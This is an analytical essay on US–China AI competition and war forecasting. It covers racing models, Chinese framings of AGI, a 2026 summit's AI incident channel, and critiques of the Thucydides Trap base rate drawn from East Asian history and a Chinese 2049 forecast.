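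How much it matters whether China is racing depends on one's assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, the same model that Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei used in PLA Daily. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. In this model, a country always does better by racing, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 2 instead of 0 if it does, so Washington would not need to know what Beijing was doing.

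But these scores leave out the dangers of racing, which include a preventive war and AI that escapes human control. If those dangers lower a racing country's score by 1.5, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Racing against a rival who races is worth 0.5, still better than the 0 for holding back while the rival races. Each country should then race only if it expects the other to, so a mistake about China's intentions could start a race that neither side wanted.

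Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way at all. Both groups argue for cooperation, and their advice is easier to accept if China is holding back, so independent evidence is useful. China's official plans set no targets for AGI, and Di Dongsheng's contrast between Chinese craftsmen and American seekers of immortality also suggests that China is not racing towards it.

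There is also a good deal of evidence that Chinese framings resemble American ones. In the proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the Central Committee called on China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications, which sounds like a race but is a goal about diffusion. Stronger evidence comes from March 2023, when Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, asked China's top political advisory body to treat AGI as the present-day "Two Bombs, One Satellite". He was proposing a Chinese Manhattan Project, more than a year before the American commission proposed an American one. Beijing has announced no such programme, but it could have started one in secret.

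Chinese companies are more open about their aims. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu described AGI as a step towards artificial superintelligence. By then Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. Amazon planned to invest about twice as much in a single year.

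Chinese discussion of superintelligence has been growing, though some of it expresses alarm. In October 2025 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both at Tsinghua University, signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Chinese commentators also use the language of racing when it suits them. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and other commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

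Americans have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' efforts in past technological races. They thought Germany was close to an atomic bomb when it was not. A country that has fallen behind also has good reason to deny that it was ever racing. After 1969 the Soviet Union denied that it had tried to put a man on the Moon, and many Americans believed it, but in 1989 Soviet engineers showed visitors the lunar lander they had built.

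The chip shortage makes it harder to infer Chinese developers' goals from their work, because developers with limited computing power would concentrate on cheap models and practical uses whether or not they wanted AGI. The idea of AI competition as a race is partly Western, since American writing much more often describes a finish line that gives the winner control of the world. The ambition to build AGI is not specifically Western. On the published evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build it, but the central government has not made it a national goal.

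Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) is by a foreign academic, Edemilson Paraná, so it mainly shows what the editors of a state magazine for foreigners were willing to print, not what Chinese writers think. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real, and adds that race language helps American companies argue for data centres and lighter regulation. He quotes OpenAI's statement that the United States "can and must win". He also sees a security dilemma between the two countries, as the Chinese writers Ziyuan Wang and Cai Cuihong do. The essay's opening repeats a sentence from the Chinese foreign minister's briefing on the September summit almost word for word, without quotation marks.

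### China's proposals for governing AI

China officially frames AI as a matter of shared development under international rules rather than as a race. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. It calls for human control over AI, testing based on risk, and a larger voice for developing countries, with the United Nations at the centre. Without naming the United States, it also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies or sanctions to break supply chains.

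Premier Li Qiang made a second proposal in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan came out. He suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government released its own action plan for global AI governance the same day. The American plan, by contrast, called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and offering allies complete packages of American chips, models and standards.

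Poorer governments have good reasons to prefer Li's offer, at least on paper. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. But the Chinese proposals also suit China, because they would make chip controls illegitimate without limiting how capable Chinese models may become. An organisation in Shanghai would help China write the rules, as Xi recommended in 2014.

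### Two accounts of the Washington summit

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments reached an agreement that included both of their framings. American and Chinese officials had held one round of AI talks under Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first under Trump.

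The American and Chinese governments had already described Trump's May visit to Beijing differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine. After the meeting, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' English wording from September. China also issued a Chinese-language list of eight points on which Xi and Trump had agreed.

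| | White House | Chinese official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI"; 人工智能 in the Chinese list |
| Agreement to use that name | Both sides agreed | Absent from the eight points |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
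| Emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The Chinese and American versions are the same in substance but use different names for the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government went on writing "AI". Trump signed an executive order on 29 September replacing the old term, according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). A researcher who counts mentions of superintelligence in American documents will therefore find a sharp rise that has nothing to do with a race to build it.

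The governments also describe the wider relationship differently. The Chinese list begins with a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (尊重、公平、对等). The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit leaves out respect and refers only to a "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship", words Trump usually uses about tariffs. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the terms a much broader meaning in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang said that respect covers each country's political system and "core interests", a phrase that for Beijing includes Taiwan, that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and that reciprocity rules out bullying. The American Action Plan's goal of global dominance would be hard to defend under that definition of fairness.

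Wang also said the presidents had agreed that their countries should "leverage respective strengths rather than guard against each other" in AI. The White House passage on the dialogue contains nothing similar. Washington kept its chip controls, which guard against China, and in November extended them to data centres abroad.

AI comes seventh in the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta. The order may mean little, but it doesn't suggest that Beijing wanted to present AI as central to the relationship. The fourth point is about the two countries' alliance in the Second World War. Xi and Trump thus chose a past that both can celebrate and in which Japan was the enemy. Wang was more explicit about Japan, mentioning the Tokyo war crimes trials and the danger of renewed militarism.

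Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that on the last day Xi told Trump the future of the relationship was bright, in keeping with the trend of history, but the road would be winding. His remarks echo a speech Mao gave in October 1945 after talks with the Nationalists in Chongqing. The American ambassador had helped arrange those talks, and full-scale civil war began the next year. Chinese leaders use the phrase about all sorts of difficulties, so Xi was probably not predicting a similar failure.

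### From Washington to Shenzhen

The channel for AI incidents was the summit's most practical result. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought new working groups could stop disputes from growing. Some Americans compared the channel to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

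Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which AI incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An American laboratory that loses control of a model may not want to tell Beijing, and Chinese officials would have similar reservations. Experience with other channels is also discouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The two militaries promised in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication soon, but an accident with a military AI system might be covered by neither the memorandum nor the new channel.

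Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American work on the channel, in talks with Chinese economic and trade officials. These negotiators know each other well, which should help. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so either government could suspend the AI talks to win concessions in a trade dispute.

Neither president changed how he talked about AI in general. At the summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is difficult because both have also praised AI's value for global competition.

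The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific (APEC) leaders. Three days earlier, Liu and Widder still expected them to continue the dialogue there. As in Washington, Xi called for human control of AI, while Trump opposed global rules for it. The results of the officials' dialogue that month are much less clear. The incident channel could survive the presidents' disagreement, because two governments can warn each other about accidents without global rules. China's proposed world organisation would have more trouble, because it could do little about the most capable models without the United States, which builds them.

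## What a forecast built only on Western cases would miss

China and the United States have not fought since China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, so nobody can look up how often a rivalry like theirs ends in war. Forecasters usually choose a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar, and count how often war occurred in it. They then adjust this frequency, called the base rate, for whatever is unusual about the present case. Choosing the cases takes most of the judgement, and a forecaster who knows only European history will choose European ones.

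### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison's team at Harvard compiled the best-known reference class for forecasting a war between China and the United States. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve led to war, a base rate of 75 percent. The table groups them by region, with the ruling power first.

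| Region | Rivalries | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and its empires | Portugal–Spain (no war); France–Hapsburgs; Hapsburgs–Sweden; Dutch Republic–England; France–Britain; Britain–France; France and Britain–Russia; France–Germany; Britain–Germany before 1914; Soviet Union, France and Britain–Germany before 1939; Britain and France–Germany since 1990 (no war) | 9 of 11 |
| Europe and the Ottoman Empire | Hapsburgs–Ottomans | 1 of 1 |
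| Atlantic | Britain–United States (no war) | 0 of 1 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | China and Russia–Japan (1894–1905); United States–Japan (1941–45) | 2 of 2 |
| Worldwide | United States–Soviet Union (no war) | 0 of 1 |

Japan is the rising power in both Asian cases. China appears once, as an ageing power that lost to Japan in 1895, so none of the sixteen cases shows how other countries reacted to a rising China. The cases are also far from independent, because Britain, or England before it, appears in eight and Germany is the rising power in four. Even if they were independent, twelve wars in sixteen cases would be compatible with a true rate of war anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent.

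The 75 percent figure is also not tied to any fixed period. Some of these rivalries lasted for generations, and the one between the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans lasted most of two centuries. If a rivalry lasts fifty years and the risk is the same each year, a 75 percent chance of war over the whole period is about 2.7 percent a year, or 24 percent over a decade. Quoting 75 percent in an argument about the next few years therefore overstates the danger, even if the cases were counted correctly.

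Allison has described the purpose of the count in two ways. Allison (2015), in *The Thucydides Trap*, presented the twelve wars as the finding of his team's research, and the Belfer Center's *Destined for War* page still says that "the most likely outcome is war". But in *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison denies that he meant the cases as a database for statistical analysis. He wanted to learn from them, especially from the four that ended peacefully. Sixteen cases are better suited to that purpose, but "most likely" is a statistical claim, and it's the one readers remember. The host of Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, observed in *Is a US-China Thucydides Trap Unavoidable?* that much analysis of AI treats the trap as inevitable and therefore the competition with China as existential.

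### Which rivalries count

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team chose the cases by reading broad histories such as Paul Kennedy's, noting every contest between major rising and ruling powers, and using *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. Because they were looking for "the entire universe of cases" and not a sample, they thought the usual concerns about selection bias did not apply.

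That defence works only if the histories the team started from cover all the relevant cases. Most of those books are about Europe or the rise of the West, and the team left regional rivalries and rivalries among lesser powers for a second phase. Yet the team had already included Sweden's challenge in northern Europe and Japan's in East Asia, which were also regional. It's hard to see what rule would justify including Sweden in 1630 but not the Manchus, who were about to take over the largest country in the world.

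Researchers at New York University who tried to replicate Allison's project found that his team had never formally defined "rising" or "ruling". The team admit that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, and they seem to have relied partly on how frightened people were at the time. Russia counts as the rising power before the Crimean War of 1853–56, although the war showed how backward its army was. The Soviet Union also counts as rising, and a 1960s American economics textbook did project that its economy would overtake America's by the mid-1980s. Fear of a power's rise can cause a war whether or not the power is really rising, but a forecaster then needs a measure of fear, which GDP figures don't provide.

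The most thorough critique is by the political scientist Steve Chan (2019), who in *Thucydides' Trap* calls Allison's theory attractive and popular but thinks it leaves out important factors. In an *H-Diplo* roundtable on Chan's later book, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) mostly agree with his criticisms of Allison, though some defend the older academic theory of power transitions. Jack Levy of Rutgers University objects that Allison treats the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, although their naval race was basically over by 1912 and German leaders in 1914 feared Russia most. Levy also points out that contests for a region and for the world may work differently, and that Allison's count mixes them.

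These objections hardly change the rate, which falls from 75 to 73 percent if the First World War is removed. But they cast doubt on what it means, because cases as different as Sweden's war in Germany and the Cold War may not be the same kind of event. Chan worries that leaders who come to believe power transitions are dangerous may treat a rival as an enemy and so bring the danger about.

### Fifteen hundred years in East Asia

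In *Beyond Power Transitions*, Xinru Ma of Stanford and David Kang, whose criticism of Jeffrey Ding's account of Japan came up earlier, study East Asian history from about 500 to 1900 instead. They count changes of regime, such as the fall of a dynasty, and find that internal challenges set off almost every one. They argue that even the exceptions look little like a rising state overtaking a declining one.

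Kang told Chiusi (2024), in *Challenging Western Views*, that great powers tend to "die by suicide, not murder". European states of similar size fought for small advantages, but China was so much larger than Korea, Japan or Vietnam that none of them could hope to replace it, and they concentrated on living beside it. Ma and Kang call the result a "common conjecture", a shared understanding of who ranked where and how each state should behave. Korean envoys regularly took tribute to the Chinese court and performed the rituals of a lesser state, while Korea largely ran its own affairs. After a war or the fall of a dynasty, this understanding helped the region return to its old pattern.

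Kang's earlier, narrower count, which Peter Turchin discusses in an article, found only two wars among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam in the 473 years from 1368 to 1841: China's occupation of Vietnam in the early fifteenth century and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592. European states of the same period could fight two wars in a decade.

Some of Kang's examples fit his conclusion imperfectly. He told Chiusi that the Song and Chosŏn dynasties were among those that collapsed from within. But the Mongols conquered the Song, as Kang says elsewhere, and Japan annexed Chosŏn Korea in 1910. Internal weakness helped the conquerors in both cases, but it also helped many conquerors in Europe.

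The opposite problem arises with the Sui dynasty, which counts as an internal collapse because it fell to rebels in 618. Its rulers had just exhausted the country in a series of failed invasions of Koguryŏ, a kingdom in Korea and Manchuria. A coder who has to choose between "internal" and "external" will lose the most useful fact, that the invasions caused the revolt.

### A treaty and an invasion

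The Song made peace with the Khitans in 1005 by agreeing to pay them, and the peace lasted because of its terms. The Khitans' Liao dynasty held sixteen northern prefectures, including the site of modern Beijing. A Chinese general had given them this land in the 930s in return for help in taking the throne. Song armies tried to recover it in 979 and 986 and lost both times. In 1004 the Liao emperor and his mother led an army south to Chanyuan, close to the Song capital at Kaifeng. Some ministers wanted the Song emperor to flee, but the chief minister, Kou Zhun, persuaded him to go to the front. A crossbow bolt killed one of the leading Liao generals.

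Neither side was confident of winning, so they negotiated. The Song promised 100,000 ounces of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year. The two emperors agreed to address each other as brothers, keep the land they held and build no new fortifications along the border. The payments cost much less than war, and the Song got a good deal of the silver back through trade. The peace lasted for more than a century.

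The peace between the Song and the Liao ended because the Song still wanted the prefectures. In 1120 they allied with the Jurchens, a new power to the north-east, against the Liao. The Jurchens destroyed the Liao, saw how weak the Song army was and took Kaifeng in 1127. A century later the Song allied with the Mongols against the Jurchens. Kang told ChinaTalk that this obsession with lost territory blinded Song leaders to the Mongol threat. That explains why they chose such dangerous allies, but not why they held out against the Mongols for four decades.

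The treaty fits poorly with Kang's larger argument, because the two emperors made peace as near equals and neither accepted a lower rank. The two rivals settled on written terms when neither could win, which is closer to the Cold War than to Korean tribute missions.

The Imjin War of 1592–98 shows that a stable hierarchy can also fail suddenly. Toyotomi Hideyoshi had just unified Japan and meant to conquer China by way of Korea. By Kang's figures, he mobilised 300,000 troops and 700 ships. The Spanish Armada of 1588 had about 20,000 troops and 130 ships. Hideyoshi's soldiers took Seoul within three weeks of landing. But the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin cut their supply lines at sea, the Ming sent armies to help Korea, and the Japanese withdrew after Hideyoshi died.

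Japan was much weaker than Ming China, so a theory that expects war when two powers are nearly equal would not have predicted the invasion. Ma and Kang can also point out that China and Korea did not invade Japan in revenge, that Korea restored relations within about ten years, and that there was no comparable war among the three until 1894. But the common conjecture did not restrain the one ruler who rejected it. By 1592 Korea and Japan had been at peace for most of two centuries, and a forecast based on that record would have wrongly predicted continued peace.

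The next war, the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95, fits the Western theory better. It is good evidence for the claim in the title of Porter's (2022) reply to Kang, "Thucydides Lives in Asia". Andrew Greve and Jack Levy found that Japan's leaders held back through several earlier crises and chose war only once they had reached parity with China. Japan's leaders wanted security and trade in Korea, but also recognition as a great power, which a China-centred order denied them.

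### Did China fight when it was strong?

Much of the argument over Chinese forecasts is about strategic culture, the idea that a country's traditions give it lasting habits in war and diplomacy. Chinese officials often say China's tradition is peaceful, but several scholars who have studied its wars disagree.

In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Iain Johnston of Harvard examined the seven military classics that Chinese officers studied and the advice that Ming officials gave their emperors about the Mongols. He described two traditions. One is Confucian and treats force as a last resort after good government and diplomacy. The other, which he called "parabellum", from the Latin for "prepare for war", assumes that conflict is constant and that the surest way to deal with an enemy is to destroy it. Johnston concluded that the second tradition guided what the Ming did and that they mostly used the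 first to justify it. They tended to attack when they were strong and to bargain or build walls when they were weak. By his count, the Ming fought about one external war a year, mostly against Mongols and other peoples outside the smaller group of states that Kang counted.

Yuan-kang Wang asked the same question about the Song and the Ming in *Harmony and War* (2011) and reached a similar answer. He explains their behaviour by relative power and thinks Confucian culture did little to restrain them. The Song fit his account well, since they attacked the Liao twice and accepted the treaty only after both attacks had failed.

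In *‘Getting Asia right’* (2023), Victoria Hui of the University of Notre Dame extends the record both earlier and later, beginning with the Han dynasty, which annexed northern Vietnam in 111 BC and conquered part of Korea soon afterwards. The Sui invaded Koguryŏ, and the Tang destroyed it in 668 with Korean help. The Song invaded Vietnam in 981 and again in the 1070s. The Ming occupied Vietnam from 1407 until a revolt drove them out in the 1420s, and the Qing sent an army there in 1788 that also lost. Kang emphasises that the border China and Vietnam negotiated in 1084 is still in place, but by Hui's dates the negotiation followed a Chinese invasion that the Vietnamese had driven back.

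Hui's *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* draws a different explanation of the peace from the same history. It argues that each dynasty came to prefer peace after learning that a campaign in Korea or Vietnam could empty the treasury and set off peasant rebellions. Korean rulers did not simply accept their place. In the early fifteenth century, King T'aejong told his officials to serve the Ming sincerely while strengthening the country's fortifications and storing supplies.

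Hui also criticises how both sides use culture. Some scholars say Confucianism made China peaceful, and Yuan-kang Wang says power politics overrode a peaceful Confucianism. Hui thinks Confucian texts can justify either war or peace, so they can't explain why a government chose one over the other. This seems right, so a forecaster who learns that Xi Jinping has quoted Mencius learns very little about whether he would fight over Taiwan.

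The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly describe different cases. Kang mostly describes settled states after about the year 1000 that used Chinese characters and copied Chinese institutions. Johnston mostly describes the northern frontier, and many of Hui's examples are earlier. Both records are real, but a forecaster who relies on the peaceful one has to explain why today's United States, which doesn't closely resemble either Korea or the Mongols, is more like Korea.

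### Pooling the two records

The simplest way to correct a Western reference class is to add East Asian cases to it. Allison counts 12 wars in 16 cases, a base rate of 75 percent. If *k* of *n* East Asian cases ended in war, the pooled rate is (12 + *k*)/(16 + *n*). A hypothetical East Asian record of 3 wars in 10 cases would lower the rate to 15/26, or 58 percent.

Real cases are harder to count because the total depends on the definition of a case. A strict coding uses Allison's definition, which requires a rising state to threaten the region's leading power. Among the four states in Kang's narrower count, between 1368 and 1841, only Hideyoshi's Japan clearly qualifies. China's occupation of Vietnam does not, because the stronger state attacked the weaker one. Including the northern powers and starting with the Song adds four more well-known cases, all of which led to war: the Liao against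 the Song, the Jurchens against the Liao and the Song, the Mongols against the Jurchens and the Song, and the Manchus against the Ming.

Ma and Kang use a loose coding that counts changes of regime. China had seven major ones in their period, in 618, 907, 960, 1127, 1279, 1368 and 1644. Outside powers conquered the north in 1127 and the whole country in 1279. Whether 1644 was also an outside conquest is disputed, because Chinese rebels had taken Beijing and the last Ming emperor to rule there had hanged himself before the Manchus arrived.

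| East Asian cases added | Wars (*k*) | Cases (*n*) | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12/16 = 75% |
| Hypothetical record | 3 | 10 | 15/26 = 58% |
| Strict: China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam only | 1 | 1 | 13/17 = 76% |
| Strict, with the northern powers | 5 | 5 | 17/21 = 81% |
| Loose: China's dynastic changes | 2 | 7 | 14/23 = 61% |
| Loose, with 1644 as a war between states | 3 | 7 | 15/23 = 65% |

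These counts are rough. The strict list almost certainly leaves out rivalries that ended quietly, because historians write less about wars that did not happen. Counting the century of peace after 1005 as a separate case, for example, lowers the 81 percent to 77. Even so, the East Asian record lowers the base rate only under the loose coding.

The loose coding also compares different kinds of event. Allison's cases test whether two states fought when one threatened to overtake the other, whereas the fall of a dynasty changes who rules a single state. The European equivalents are the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the Russian Revolution, which Allison's team did not score as peaceful power transitions. A fair comparison would add them to the Western side too, which would lower the Western war rate even without the Asian cases. The loose rate also has no clear lower limit, because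 it can be reduced further by adding the many coups and rebellions in Korea, Vietnam and Japan. Adding fifteen cases, three of them wars, is enough to push the pooled rate below half.

Ma and Kang have shown that contests between a rising and a ruling power were rare in East Asia, and that powerful states there usually fell for other reasons. They have not shown that such contests are safer there. Their work could support an argument that China and the United States won't fight, but only on the grounds that one of them may run into trouble at home first.

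Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for every row of the table. Only one of Allison's sixteen cases, the Cold War, is a rivalry between two nuclear-armed powers, and East Asian cases from before 1900 add none. Twelve of Allison's fourteen cases from before 1945 ended in war, a rate of 86 percent, and neither of the two later cases did. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which turns 0 out of 2 into 1 out of 4, or 25 percent. That figure mostly reflects the imaginary cases, but a forecaster who thinks nuclear weapons changed great-power war has good reason to start nearer to 25 percent than to 75.

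### Mistakes that better counting won't fix

A forecaster with a good base rate can still misunderstand the rivalry by assuming it has a finish line, as many American writers on AGI do. Power transition theorists similarly expect the danger to peak when the challenger catches up. But Levy notes that they have never settled whether war comes before or after the overtaking. They usually define parity as 80 percent of the leader's power. If power is measured by GDP, China is still below that mark at market exchange rates but passed it years ago after adjusting for prices. The most dangerous moment could therefore be in the past or the future, depending on the measure used.

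Forecasters also tend to treat embargoes only as a way to slow a rival. They ask how many months the chip controls have delayed Chinese developers, and may forget that controls can also create customers for Chinese chipmakers or give a government a reason to fight. They don't need an Asian source for the second possibility. Allison's team blame the American oil embargo of 1941 for Japan's decision to attack, and quote Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, who admitted that Washington had misjudged the risks Japan's leaders would take. Those leaders saw the conquest of Asia as a matter of their regime's survival. The chip controls threaten China much less than the oil embargo threatened Japan, but American officials could similarly misjudge the risks China's leaders would take over Taiwan.

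A forecaster who compares only two rival powers overlooks third countries. Hideyoshi attacked China through Korea. In 1894 a Korean king asked for Chinese troops to help put down a rebellion, Japan sent its own, and the two armies were soon at war. The only war between China and the United States was also fought in Korea, from 1950 to 1953, but neither Allison's team nor Ma and Kang include it in their reference classes. Allison's team left it out because China in 1950 was far too weak to displace the United States, and Ma and Kang's cases end half a century earlier. A war can start over a third country without any power transition. By the Belfer Center's count, only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria for inclusion.

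In *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, Ming Wan (2026) argues that alliances matter more than the shift in power. Wan thinks the United States and China are each less likely to be drawn into another country's quarrel because Donald Trump has weakened America's alliances and China avoids binding ones. That argument suits 1914 but is weaker for Taiwan, where doubts about American support might encourage Beijing to attack.

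Kang expects Asian countries to stay out if they can. He told Chiusi that South Korea keeps good relations with both powers and had made clear it would not let its bases be used in a war over Taiwan. But he was too quick to dismiss contrary evidence. When an interviewer raised Japan's military build-up, Kang called much of it performative, and Japan's defence budget has grown considerably since.

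The most useful possibility Ma and Kang add is domestic collapse. A count that sorts rivalries only into war and no war treats the Cold War as a success for peace and omits the breakup of the Soviet Union. A historian of Chinese dynasties would find that ending familiar. Allison's list of ways he could be wrong includes the failure of Xi's attempt to revive the Party, and even the chance that Xi might slip in the bathtub. He sensibly advises American planners not to rely on such events, but a forecast should still include them, along with political trouble in the United States.

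### Chinese texts full of European cases

Much of the Chinese writing discussed in the earlier sections draws on foreign history, so a reader who responds to the Western bias in these forecasts by treating every Chinese text as the expression of an ancient culture would be overcorrecting. Jin Canrong, Feng Zhaokui and CICIR's analysts all argued from European, American or Soviet history. Even the phrase "great changes unseen in a century" refers back to the collapse of British dominance after the First World War and the rise of the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary.

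Some Chinese and American forecasts draw on the same sources, so they are less independent than they look. If a Harvard professor and a Beijing think tank both conclude from the same books by Paul Kennedy that rising powers meet resistance, their agreement is only weak confirmation. A forecaster would learn more from cases that Chinese authors use and Americans neglect, such as the Song dynasty.

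Chinese scholars also disagree about their own tradition. Hui cites Shi Yinhong, a well-known international relations scholar in Beijing, who calls the Han emperor Wu a "warlord" and doubts that the Chinese have really been so Confucian. Shi finds a tradition in Chinese history that is "more Napoleonic than Napoleon". A forecast based on Chinese culture therefore depends on whether the forecaster accepts Shi's account or that of the diplomats who describe the culture as peaceful.

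### A Chinese forecast for 2049

In a 2020 book, Yi Changliang made one of the most ambitious Chinese forecasts, predicting China's "composite national strength" (综合国力) in 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Yi heads the editorial board of a journal run by China's economic planning agency. The Center for Strategic Translation published his recommendations in English as *China's Composite National Strength in 2049*, with an introduction that explains his method.

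Yi adds up a country's economic strength (E), military strength (M), and basic and applied science (Aa and Ab), then reduces the total by a risk factor, α, which grows with internal turmoil. He multiplies the result by the country's soft power (S) and strategic competence (Q). A measure of democratisation, β, increases soft power because Yi assumes that other countries think better of a modern and democratic one, which is an unusual assumption for someone who works for the Chinese state.

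| | 2010 | 2049 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 43.08 | 239.96 | 4.5% |
| United States | 200.00 | 432.95 | 2.0% |
| China as a share of the US | 22% | 55% | |

In Yi's forecast, China is still far behind by the date when the Party expects to have completed the national revival. If each country's growth rate held steady, China would catch up around 2073. Xinhua was much more confident in a 2017 commentary, promising that China would "re-ascend to the top of the world" by 2050.

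Yi meant the numbers partly as a warning. They are based on the assumption that China will go on imitating foreign technology, which his recommendations are meant to prevent. He wants companies to compete, the state to pay for basic research, and universities to abolish tenure so that only the best scientists keep their jobs. The forecast is hard to test because if China does better than predicted, Yi can say that it took his advice. By 2026 the assumption already looked too pessimistic for batteries and AI models, and more reasonable for advanced chips.

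His model does include domestic turmoil, which a count of wars leaves out. But the turmoil term, α, only shrinks a country's score, and the dynasties that Ma and Kang study did not shrink gradually to zero. The model also multiplies the whole score by Q, a country's strategic competence, which nobody can measure directly. Halving Q halves the score, however large the country's economy or army. Raising China's Q by about 80 percent would put China level with the United States in 2049, and halving Q would leave it with little more than a quarter of American strength. The method is too imprecise to justify scores to two decimal places.

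The formula, as the editors describe it, also has no term for what other countries do. Yi scores China and the United States separately, as if neither could affect the other's growth. The American chip controls came two years after the book, and the Dutch and Japanese governments later supported them by limiting sales of chipmaking machines. An American forecaster who counts only Chinese and American computing power also leaves out the Dutch and Japanese.

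Yi's β also has a weakness, because a democracy can lose goodwill through its conduct and his assumption allows for this only if he scores the loss elsewhere. Kang told Chiusi that surveys of South-East Asian elites show many coming to see China as the more honest broker, partly because of American policy on Gaza and Ukraine.

Yi also expects an elite of brilliant scientists to make the discoveries and the rest of the economy to absorb them quickly. Ding's history of industrial revolutions suggests that absorbing discoveries is the slower step and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Yi proposes a system for spreading knowledge, but he places his hopes in the elite. If Ding is right, a country could follow Yi's advice and win Nobel Prizes, yet still fall short of what it hoped to achieve by 2049.
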